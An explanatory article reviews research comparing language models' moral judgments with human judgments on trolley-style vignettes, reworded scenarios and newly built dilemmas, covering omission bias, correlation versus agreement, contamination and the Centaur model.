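# How Language Models Judge New and Altered Moral Dilemmas Compared with People

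## What is compared, and what counts as a difference

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Psychologists and computer scientists ask them moral questions and compare their answers with people's, mostly using short stories that psychologists wrote to study human judgment. Models and people agree closely on the best-known stories. They agree much less reliably when someone rewords a story, changes the form of the question or writes a new story, and a growing number of experiments measure how much their answers differ in these cases.

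### Stories and verdicts

A moral vignette is a short written story about an action for a reader to judge. Experimenters like vignettes because, as *Deciphering moral intuition* explains, they can vary several features of a situation independently and see which ones change the judgment.

The most famous vignettes concern a runaway trolley. In the switch case, the trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, one death saves five people. According to *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), philosophers devised such cases because the major ethical theories lead to conflicting verdicts on them. Someone who looks only at outcomes will take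 the cost–benefit option, which breaks a moral rule for the greater good, while someone who believes that one may not kill will take the rule option and leave the trolley alone.

Most people do some of each. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one worker in the switch case, 72% would do so in the loop case, where the worker's body stops the trolley on the side track, and 51% would push the man. The order was the same in every country. The usual explanation is that the death at the switch is a side effect of saving the five, whereas the large man's death is the means of saving them, and that pushing him takes personal force. The visitors were volunteers, and about a third were young men with a college education, so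 the order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

In trolley cases, the cost–benefit option nearly always means acting and the rule option means doing nothing. A person who answers "don't" may therefore be following a rule or may just prefer not to get involved, and this ambiguity matters a good deal for language models. *Beyond Trolleyology* separates the two explanations with a reversed footbridge case, in which a man is already falling towards the track, where his body would stop the trolley, and a bystander could grab his arm. Following the rule now means grabbing him, and the cost–benefit option is to do nothing.

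Researchers collect verdicts in several ways. Awad and colleagues used a forced choice, showing two pictures side by side and asking what the man in blue should do. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, used a rating scale from −100 (as immoral as possible) to 0 (not immoral at all). Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people and models for a yes or no and then for a justification in their own words. The method affects which differences an experimenter can detect. A rating can change by a few points without changing the yes or no, though near the midpoint even a tiny change can turn a yes into a no.

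Even yes-or-no answers can be hard to compare when people are divided. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, gathered 62 moral stories from published experiments and asked 25 people about each. They called a story ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people answered yes. By that definition, 29 stories, nearly half the set, had no clear human majority for a model to match. With only 25 people per story, chance alone will often shift the share answering yes by ten percentage points where opinion is evenly split.

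With a model, unlike a person, researchers can sometimes read the probability it assigns to "yes" and to "no" as its next word. Otherwise they ask the same question many times and count the answers. Elicitation means the whole process of getting an answer, including the instructions, the labels on the answers and the order in which they appear.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The program then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares the draw to rolling a die on which more likely words have more sides.

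Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model. A base model is hard to question because, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, it treats an instruction as text to complete. If asked about pushing a man off a bridge, it may well produce more exam questions instead of an answer.

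Further training turns the base model into a fine-tuned model, such as a helpful chatbot. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Then people rank alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the ranked pairs. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that a program has verified, but no program can verify a moral judgement, such as whether the man should stay on the bridge.

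*Controllable AI* (2026) describes training on examples as mostly drawing out and formatting abilities the base model already has. If that also holds for moral judgment, a chatbot's verdict on a vignette depends heavily on what people have written about such cases, and fine-tuning mainly affects which of those views the chatbot expresses and in what tone.

Trolley and lifeboat problems are so widely discussed online that *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats them as likely to be in the training text, and so uses newly written dilemmas. Research papers also reproduce such problems. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, an open-access paper, prints its switch vignettes in full, including the answer options. A model may have been trained on a single page that contains the story, the usual verdict and a long argument about the verdict. When test questions appear in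 the training material, the problem is called data contamination.

It is harder to say how much models remember. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) took everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. It had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language, then asked the model three times whether the retelling came from that forum. Only 7.2% of the posts went unrecognized all three times. But recognizing the genre doesn't show that the model remembers the verdict.

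Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested memory more directly, with four published psychology questionnaires and 21 models. When they blanked out the key word of an item, the models restored it 39% of the time on average. GPT-5, one of the strongest models, did best, at 79%. When they asked for a whole item by number, the average attempt was no closer to the original than a generic definition of the trait would have been. Contamination was weaker for the questionnaire on moral foundations than for those on personality and values. The study used questionnaires, not vignettes, but its results make it reasonable to worry that models partly remember the famous stories.

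A model that gives the same verdict as people on the footbridge case may have learned what bothers people about pushing a man, or it may be completing a familiar text in the usual way. Both would produce the same answer to the original wording, so experimenters change the wording to tell them apart.

### Harm by acting and harm by standing by

Omission bias comes up often in these experiments. It is the human tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting.

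Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, recount a classic demonstration from 1991. John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan Lendl, a much better player, and knows that cayenne pepper makes Lendl ill. The house salad dressing contains cayenne. In one ending, John recommends the dressing to Lendl. In the other, John is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it himself, and John says nothing. Of 33 people who compared the endings, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. The other 23 saw no difference, which people overlook when they describe omission bias as a universal human trait.

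The harm in the tennis story is the same either way. In a vaccination experiment that Baron and Ritov also describe, people tolerated more harm to avoid acting. They imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying of flu, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. Most would vaccinate only if the vaccine's death rate was well below 9 in 10,000. Their highest acceptable rate averaged about 5 in 10,000, half the risk of the disease, and some would accept no risk at all.

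Later studies support the tennis result. Jamison and colleagues repeated the study with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending, so nobody could compare the two and reason about consistency. People still rated the recommendation more immoral than the silence, by a little under half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread). *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size, though with a wide margin of error and some sign that null results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions themselves.

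Whether this is a mistake is a separate question. Baron and Ritov call it a bias because it stops people from getting the outcomes they want, but a philosopher who thinks killing is worse than letting die would not call it a mistake.

### Three ways to change a story

Take a made-up vignette: "Mara finds a wallet with 400 euros in it on a bus and keeps the money."

A meaning-preserving change alters the wording, order or format but not the moral facts, so the verdict should stay the same. One example is rewording a case to read, "On a bus, Mara comes across a wallet containing 400 euros. She keeps the money." Another is listing "not wrong" before "wrong" among the answers.

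A meaning-changing edit is a small change of wording that alters the moral facts. In "Mara finds *her* wallet with 400 euros in it on a bus and keeps the money," changing one word makes the wallet Mara's own, so there is no longer anything to object to. The verdict may have to change after such an edit, but a model that judges by the sentence's overall appearance will keep the old one.

A newly built dilemma is a case written for the study, usually from a template, so that it is unlikely to be in the training text. For example, one might read, "A seed vault is flooding. Ines can close a gate that saves five technicians but sends the water into a side tunnel, where a sixth will drown." In a companion version, Ines might stop the water by wedging the sixth technician into the gate, so that his death becomes the means of saving the others. There is no published verdict for the model to reproduce.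 Its verdicts should follow the human pattern across the two versions, and the experimenter has to ask people to find out what that pattern is.

It is not always clear whether two versions of a dilemma are equivalent. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) recast the trolley problem as a plane crash, treated the new version as equivalent, and found that most of the models it tested answered the two inconsistently. But people may have views about pilots and passengers that they do not have about trolleys. If people also answer the two versions differently, the inconsistency does not distinguish the models from people.

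### People as the measuring stick

McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments and found that positive or negative framing shifts people's moral judgments, modestly but measurably. Requiring a model's verdict to stay the same under every change that preserves meaning would therefore hold it to a standard people don't meet. Perfect consistency is also easy to achieve, since a model that calls everything wrong has it.

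The better standard is the human baseline, the verdicts people give on the same items under the same change. Write *h* for the average human verdict, *m* for the model's, *v* for the original vignette and *v′* for the changed one. Agreement on the original means that *m*(*v*) is close to *h*(*v*). The comparison of interest is between two shifts:

*m*(*v′*) − *m*(*v*)  and  *h*(*v′*) − *h*(*v*).

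Suppose, on a scale from −4 to 4, that people rate Mara at −2 for keeping a stranger's money and at 0 for keeping her own. A model that gives −2 both times matches people on the original case but misses the two-point rise. A model that gives −3 and then −1 is one point harsher than people in both cases, but its rating rises by the same two points. Both the missing rise and the extra harshness count as differences from people, but they are separate problems.

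In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to opinion surveys, using 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs contained changes known to sway people's answers, such as reversing the answer options, and others contained changes known not to, such as typos. A humanlike model would change its answers in response to the first kind but not the second. None of the nine models did this, and all of them responded significantly to scrambled letters. Compared with their base models, the models trained on human ratings tended to react less to the changes that sway people and more to the typos. Simply counting changed answers would not have separated the humanlike changes from the others.

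A human baseline depends on who took part and on whether they saw one version of a dilemma or both. A model that gets each version in a fresh conversation is best compared with people who saw only one. The baseline also does not measure moral quality. Nie and colleagues report "agreement" rather than "accuracy" to avoid implying that a closer match is a better one. This is sensible because a model could match people more closely by sharing their omission bias.

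### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

In machine learning, generalization means doing a task on data the system has not seen before. Schröder and colleagues note that there is good reason to expect it when the new data come from the same source as the training data. Data unlike the training examples are called out-of-distribution. A dilemma can be new without being out-of-distribution. For example, the switch case with the workers renamed is new only in a trivial sense, because the story is otherwise very familiar. The flooded seed vault is less familiar, though it also has five people on one side and one on the other. Developers disclose little about their training text, so outsiders mostly have to guess how unfamiliar a dilemma is to a model.

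Value generalization is how the values a system shows on familiar cases carry over to unfamiliar ones. For example, if a chatbot condemns pushing the man off the footbridge, value generalization concerns what it will condemn or accept in a situation nobody has written about.

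## Standard vignettes: a near-perfect correlation and what it hides

The best-known evidence that language models judge as people do comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), a short article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They took 464 scenarios, along with people's average ratings of them, from five published papers. The acts ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5, in a version called text-davinci-003 that OpenAI has since retired, rated each scenario from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated with the human averages at .95, where 1 is the maximum.

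### How the model produced its ratings

In *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, each prompt contained an instruction, some example scenarios with ratings, and the scenario to be rated. The examples came from a pool of 16 that the researchers kept out of the test, and they gave the model a few samples of how people use the scale.

The researchers also tested for memorization by having the model complete the openings of texts, and concluded that it had not simply memorized the scenarios. That test would detect word-for-word copying, but not whether the model's training data included a lot of text about similar acts.

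Within one of the five sets, the correlation stayed above .93 for men, for women and for each age group. But GPT-3.5 disagreed with people on some individual scenarios. It did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, as people did, and it judged the killing of enemies in war more harshly. Dillion and colleagues suspected that models match people's judgments well when the morally important features are obvious, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim, and less well when two intuitions compete.

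The question in the paper's title got a good deal of attention. Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, wondered in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) whether it is still necessary to ask people a question if GPT gives the same answers they do. The paper itself was more modest. It called the .95 correlation "just one anecdote" and declared human participants "safe for now". It recommended using models to try out half-formed ideas, test questions before a real study and provide an extra check afterward, and it advised researchers to let a model's answers shift their beliefs only slightly. Its reasons included that the training text mostly represents Western English speakers and that a model behaves like a single participant however many times it is asked.

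### Correlation is not agreement

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It is indifferent to whether the ratings are the same. Suppose people and a model rate four acts on the −4 to 4 scale:

| Act | People's average | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a charity box | −2 | −4 |
| Mocking a waiter | −1 | −2 |
| Giving up a seat on a bus | 1 | 2 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 4 |

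The usual (Pearson) correlation between human ratings *h* and model ratings *m* is

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² · Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²],

where *h̄* and *m̄* are the averages over all the acts. Both averages are 0 here. The top line is 8 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 20, and the bottom line is √(10 × 40) = 20, so *r* = 1. Yet every one of the model's ratings is twice as extreme as it should be, and the average error is 1.5 points. A different model that added 1.5 to every human rating would also score a perfect 1, and it would approve of mocking the waiter.

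Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher whose earlier work supplied some of the 464 scenarios, compared average ratings from 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the predictions of text-davinci-003 and the later GPT-4o. The correlations were high, but the predictions differed clearly from the human average in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

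Schröder and colleagues found the same pattern with 30 of the original scenarios, before rewording them to change their meaning. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 or higher, but GPT-4o-mini's average rating was more extreme than the human average for 29 of the 30. For instance, people rated executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops −2.49 on average, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −4 every time.

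A rater could reach a correlation of .99 on these 30 acts without distinguishing degrees of good or bad. All the acts are plainly good or plainly bad, and no human average falls between −1.9 and 2.3. Calculated from the published averages, a rater who gave 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have a correlation of .99 with people, as high as the best of the models. If the human averages were spread evenly over the scale, the same rater would still reach .87. The original .95 came from a larger and probably more mixed set, so it may well reflect some sense of degree. How much depends on how many acts in that set people rated near the middle of the scale.

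### The narrow spread of answers

Across the 60 situations, one of Grizzard's models gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. Part of this difference arises because the human ratings are averages over many people, which almost never coincide exactly, while a model that answers in round numbers will repeat scores. But Ohio State University also reports that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. A model that scores two lies −3 can't help a psychologist understand why one seems worse than the other.

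Models also vary little when they answer the same question repeatedly. In the data from Schröder and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's ratings ranged from about 1 to 2.4 points across scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's ratings over ten runs had a standard deviation below 0.3 on all scenarios but one. People disagreed a good deal about executing the surrendering troops, but the model's ratings did not reflect that disagreement.

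Most psychology experiments test for differences between groups or conditions, and a model can match people's average ratings without reproducing those differences. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, used the same text-davinci-003 to rerun studies from a large replication project in social psychology. The model reproduced the original result in three of the eight studies they could analyse. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and found that how closely the models matched people varied between experiments.

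Models seem to do better when asked to forecast a study's results than when their own verdicts are treated as data. The Queensland University of Technology describes a study in *Nature* in which GPT-4 estimated how people would respond in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The estimates correlated strongly with the real results. But this is again a correlation, so a forecaster who doubled the size of every effect would score just as well.

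### When people prefer the model's advice

A later study by some of the same researchers, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), seems to go further than the .95 correlation. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had people compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The study had 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not significantly different in nuance.

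An early version claimed that models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", as Scientific American reported. The published title has "perceived moral expertise", which is a better description because the study measured how much people recruited online approved of a piece of writing. Readers can admire a well-argued answer even if they had reached the opposite conclusion before reading it. The study did not test whether the advice was right, whether GPT-4o reaches the verdicts that people reach on their own, or whether the advice would have changed if the facts in the letter had been different.

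Approval of a text also depends on factors unrelated to its moral content. In the experiments by Garcia and colleagues, the length of a justification, its typos and words such as "lives" and "save" all affected whether people agreed with it. People also agreed less when they believed that a machine had written it, whether or not one had. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* found a similar effect with GPT-4, whose advice people preferred in 53.7% of dilemmas when they did not know the source and in 47% when they did. In another experiment, GPT-4's moral explanations beat those of university undergraduates, but a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the result to style.

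### Dilemmas that require harming someone

The 464 scenarios mostly describe one person doing one thing. In sacrificial dilemmas, where every option is bad, some models have endorsed the sacrifice less often than people. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same 12 scenarios that Iranian students and other bilinguals had answered in earlier studies, some in Persian and some in a second language.

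In the footbridge case, 37% of people who read it in Persian would push the man, as would 35% of those who read it in English and 50% of those who read it in Arabic. ChatGPT and Claude both answered that they would not. In a hospital case, one option was to use a comatose patient's organs to save five other people. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), 43% of Persian readers and 54% of English readers rated this option 5 or higher, while ChatGPT rated it 1 and Claude rated it 2. In a third case, 32% of Persian readers and 42% of English readers gave a 5 or higher to torturing a kidnapper to find abducted children. ChatGPT again gave a 1 and Claude a 2.

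The hospital case is better evidence than the footbridge case that the models judge differently from people. More than half of the English readers found acceptable what both models put at the bottom of the scale. In the footbridge case, both models sided with the majority on the Persian and English versions. The study appears to have recorded one answer per model, and a single "no" cannot reflect a 37 to 63 split, so siding with the majority was the closest match a model could give.

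The pattern has exceptions. Claude gave a 6 to swerving off the road and killing an elderly woman to save a mother and her children, which fewer than a quarter of people rated 5 or higher. Both models would take the hospital director's son off a ventilator to save five patients, as 55.5% of people would. When the trolley problem included a third option, a switch that would kill one worker, both models chose the switch, while people were split between pushing (27%), switching (34%) and doing nothing (39%). Some of the gap may also reflect differences between the participants, who were bilingual Iranians and mostly Muslim, and the English-speaking internet users whose writing dominates the training text.

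Other researchers describe GPT-4 in nearly opposite terms. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, whose abstract appears in Roth (2026), *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, tested it on trolley-type dilemmas and called it "outright utilitarian", meaning it chose the best total outcome. It largely ignored an instruction to decide by moral rules. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The studies used different dilemmas and prompts, and a model that will pull a switch but won't push a person will look utilitarian or strict depending on how many of the dilemmas involve a switch. A general label for a model's morality is therefore of little use without a list of the cases tested.

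### What is known of later models

A model's verdicts can change between versions. When Barabadi and colleagues repeated their scenarios, ChatGPT 5 made the same choices as ChatGPT 4 in 82% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Sonnet 3.5 in 71%. Engel and colleagues tested models from several companies and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly preferred the best total outcome.

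Later models still rank the vignettes in one of the 2023 study's five sets roughly as people do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sorted these vignettes by the kind of wrong they describe. On average, the models were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions of liberty, and milder about disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. The gap was largest for disloyalty, which OpenAI's models judged especially leniently. GPT-3.5 had excused the disloyal coaches too, so this looks like a lasting difference. Stretching the scale cannot explain this pattern, because that would make a model harsher about every kind of wrong.

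Later models also show much less hesitation than people do. In the study reported in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), leading models chose between patients who needed the same transplant. The models seldom expressed indecision, and they gave weight to different attributes than people did.

Agreement is higher when models only have to classify an act. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human annotators' majority label between 88% and 89% of the time. The annotators agreed among themselves 88% of the time, though a majority is usually easier to match than another individual. The study also collected the reasons for each label, and the models gave different moral reasons than the annotators did. If a model condemns an act for a different reason than people do, it may still condemn the act when the detail people objected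 to is removed.

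## Thirty vignettes reworded so that their meaning changes

Schröder and colleagues removed such details on purpose. They took 30 of the 464 scenarios behind the .95 correlation and wrote a second version of each, with nearly the same words but a different meaning. In one original, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". The second version changes one letter, so Person X does it "to shave him".

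### The experiment

The researchers recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants, and excluded 26 who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 374 rated either the original sentences or the reworded ones on the same scale from −4 to 4.

Four models rated the same sentences. Two came from OpenAI: GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the same family as the model in the 2023 study, and the newer GPT-4o-mini. The third was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download. The fourth was Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers trained further on about 10 million choices people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that any strange words in the sentences were not errors. As in the 2023 study, the prompt contained some rated examples. Each model answered ten times.

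Here are the average ratings for four of the pairs:

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Breaking → taking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

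GPT-4o-mini rated the shave almost as harshly as the humiliation, and freeing the guilty almost as highly as freeing the innocent. Its rating did change by more than two points for the rats, though it still disapproved where people approved. For the wounded combatant, its rating changed slightly more than people's did. So the model could react to a single word, but it seldom did. People's average rating moved by more than a point in 25 of the 30 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's in four. People's average changed sign in eight pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's in none.

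### How far the ratings moved

The simplest summary is the average size of the shift in ratings between the two versions, ignoring its direction. The next table lists it with three correlations: between a rater's own ratings of the original and reworded sentences, between each model's ratings and people's on the original sentences, and between each model's ratings and people's on the reworded ones.

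| Rater | Average shift | Original with reworded | With people, original | With people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | .54 | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | .89 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | .80 | .99 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .83 | .99 | .61 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded sentences correlated with people's at .53. The published averages imply that a rater who remembered only whether each original act was good or bad, and ignored the rewording, would reach .52. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the new sentences are therefore hardly more informative than its ratings of the originals. Llama and Centaur had higher correlations, so their ratings reflect at least some of the changes in meaning.

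We should expect some drop, because the human averages for the reworded sentences are closer together, which makes the acts harder to rank correctly. But if about half the participants rated each version, the published averages and spreads imply that a second group of the same size would give average ratings that correlate with the first group's at about .98, even on the reworded sentences.

### Comparing two correlations

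Is the difference between people's .54 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's .89 larger than chance would produce with only 30 items? Schröder and colleagues answered this with Fisher's *z*-test. Correlations near 1 vary less from sample to sample than correlations near 0, so one can't simply subtract one from the other. Fisher's formula stretches the scale to even this out:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)].

It turns .54 into 0.604 and .89 into 1.422, a difference of 0.818. The standard error of that difference depends only on the number of items:

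√[1/(30 − 3) + 1/(30 − 3)] = 0.272.

Dividing 0.818 by 0.272 gives about 3.0 (the published figure, from unrounded correlations, is 3.03). If the two correlations were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about once in a thousand tries. The researchers ran eight such tests, which made it more likely that at least one would succeed by chance, so they multiplied each probability by eight. After this correction, the GPT-3.5-Turbo result remained significant at .01, and the GPT-4o-mini result remained easily significant.

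The results for Llama and Centaur were not significant after correction. Llama's correlation of .80 gives a test value of 1.82, and its p-value rises from .035 to .28 after correction. Centaur's rises from .015 to .12. This test therefore doesn't establish that the two open models hold on to their old ratings more than people do. It doesn't establish that they behave like people either, because with 30 items it will miss all but large differences. The p-values are approximate because the formula assumes that the two correlations come from separate sets of items, and here they come from the same 30 pairs.

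The open models did worse on a second test, which checked whether one straight line could predict the reworded ratings from the original ones for people and a model together, or whether each needed its own line. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (*p* = .007) and Centaur (*p* = .003). The drop in each model's correlation with people, from .97 or more to .64 or less, also remained significant after correction in all four cases.

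### Centaur and its training

Centaur is the most interesting of the four because its makers built it to behave like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. They wrote out the experiments as text, including the choices of more than 60,000 participants, and trained Llama to predict each choice from all the text before it. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained only an added set, equal to 0.15% of the total, which took about five days on a single graphics processor.

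Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on unfamiliar material. Its training included a game in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure, and it could then predict people's choices in the same game with magic carpets. It also predicted people's responses in a gambling game with three options (the closest training games had two), in logic problems, and in six other kinds of experiment, including one on moral decisions. In the three main tests, it predicted people's responses better than plain Llama did.

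The training made almost no difference on the moral vignettes. Centaur's ratings correlated with Llama's at 1.00 on the original sentences and .92 on the reworded ones, and its average shift was only 0.07 points larger than Llama's. This is a fair counterexample to the claim about any experiment. It is weaker evidence about whether training on human answers could help, because most of the training data concerned learning and decision-making, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payoffs. There is no obvious reason why those tasks would teach a model the difference between shaming and shaving. Binz and colleagues list social psychology among the fields they still intend to add.

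A separate criticism, from Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), is that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat the last answer or switch. Liu and Ding took four of the tasks on which Centaur does best and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than psychologists' specialised models of those tasks. Even when given only the sequence of earlier choices, it beat those models on two of the four tasks.

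This criticism seems partly too harsh. The text still contained the participant's earlier choices, which did not follow the order to answer "J" every time, so it made sense to ignore the order when predicting the next choice. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the real instructions than without them, so it does use them. Still, the result shows that predicting human choices well is different from understanding the task, and is only weak evidence of it.

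### Similar text and similar meaning

Schröder and colleagues offer a general explanation for their results. A model learns from sequences of tokens and receives every question as another such sequence, so it should respond to a new text much as it would to similar texts in its training data. Nothing guarantees that it will respond alike to texts with similar meanings, or differently to texts that look alike but mean different things. In their view, fine-tuning on human ratings doesn't change this, because that training also works on text.

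Schröder and colleagues point to similar failures in the past. Language models long treated "good" and "bad" as closely related because the two words appear in similar contexts. In stories that test whether a reader can follow what a character knows, models overlooked that a container was transparent, so the character could see inside. Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that no practical procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that answers as people do on every possible input. If the proof applies to language models, they must differ from people on some inputs, but it doesn't show which ones or give any reason to expect a failure on the vignette about shaved elders in particular.

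The idea that models judge by wording predates this experiment. In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) tested GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on the ETHICS dataset, a large collection of short scenarios labelled by their moral status. On the one-sentence scenarios, labelled "wrong" or "not wrong", GPT-3 matched the labels 94.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for people. The researchers got this result by filling the prompt with labelled examples that shared words with the scenario being judged.

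Then they rewrote scenarios by hand to make GPT-3 fail, this time trying to keep the meaning the same. "I robbed the old man" became a friendly account of unburdening him by helping him take out his wallet and moving its contents elsewhere. GPT-3 no longer judged it wrong, though eight out of ten people did. When pouring coffee into a cup was reworded as "dumped the burning hot coffee", GPT-3 judged it wrong, but none of the ten people did. GPT-3's judgments were harsher when the wording sounded dangerous and milder when it sounded helpful. Some of the rewordings did change the meaning. Nine out of ten people saw nothing wrong in adopting a cat from a shelter, but only two out of ten did when the narrator wanted the cat and so "took it".

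GPT-3 changed its verdict even though the act was the same, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict for a different act. We would expect both results if the models judged the wording. The results fit less well with the claim that overall text similarity determines the verdict, because GPT-3 reversed its verdict when a few loaded words were changed in an otherwise similar sentence.

The 30 pairs present the same difficulty. The texts in the "broke"/"took" pair differ by one word, as do those in the "shame"/"shave" pair, yet GPT-4o-mini's rating moved 1.35 points for the first pair and 0.08 for the second. Loaded words such as "broke" may have more effect on the ratings, but the model still gave −3.61 when "laid off" replaced the even more loaded "executed" in the sentence about surrendering troops. Without an independent measure of how similar two texts are to a given model, the hypothesis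 can be made to fit almost any pattern after the fact. It describes the general tendency of the OpenAI models well but doesn't predict which edits they will miss.

Research on the internal workings of models has had mixed results. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models with paired sentences to separate what a sentence is about from the moral standard it expresses. Some of the models' internal units responded more to the subject matter than to the standard. In their answers, however, the models distinguished the two in 11 of 28 combinations of model and question format, and leaned the other way in none. A crude internal reaction to the topic evidently doesn't determine how a model will answer.

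### Odd sentences, worked examples and small models

Many of the reworded sentences are odd. For example, Person X closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. A sensible reader might take such a sentence for a mistake and rate what the writer probably meant. The instructions ruled this out, but people had trouble too. They gave an average rating of 1.76, which is favourable, to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them probably missed the word "into". Their ratings also varied more, with the typical standard deviation rising from about 1.6 points on the original sentences to 2.2 on the reworded ones.

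Confusion may explain part of the shift in people's ratings. In all 30 pairs, their average moved towards the middle of the scale or past it, which would also happen if people gave near-neutral ratings to sentences they didn't understand. The most informative pairs are therefore the four in which people clearly changed sides, with the average ending more than a point past zero: the prisoners, the rats, the mosquito, and a runner who originally took a shortcut to win a marathon and in the new version just "ran on the course". Only the mosquito sentence is bizarre. GPT-4o-mini stayed on its original side in all four, and odd wording can't explain why it rated running on the course to win (−3.90) slightly worse than taking the shortcut (−3.80).

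The small number of pairs is a more serious limit on generalizing from the results. The researchers wrote the reworded vignettes themselves to test a prediction that models would miss the difference in meaning. Thirty such pairs are enough to show that this failure happens, but not to estimate how often a model would miss the kind of difference that turns up in ordinary questions.

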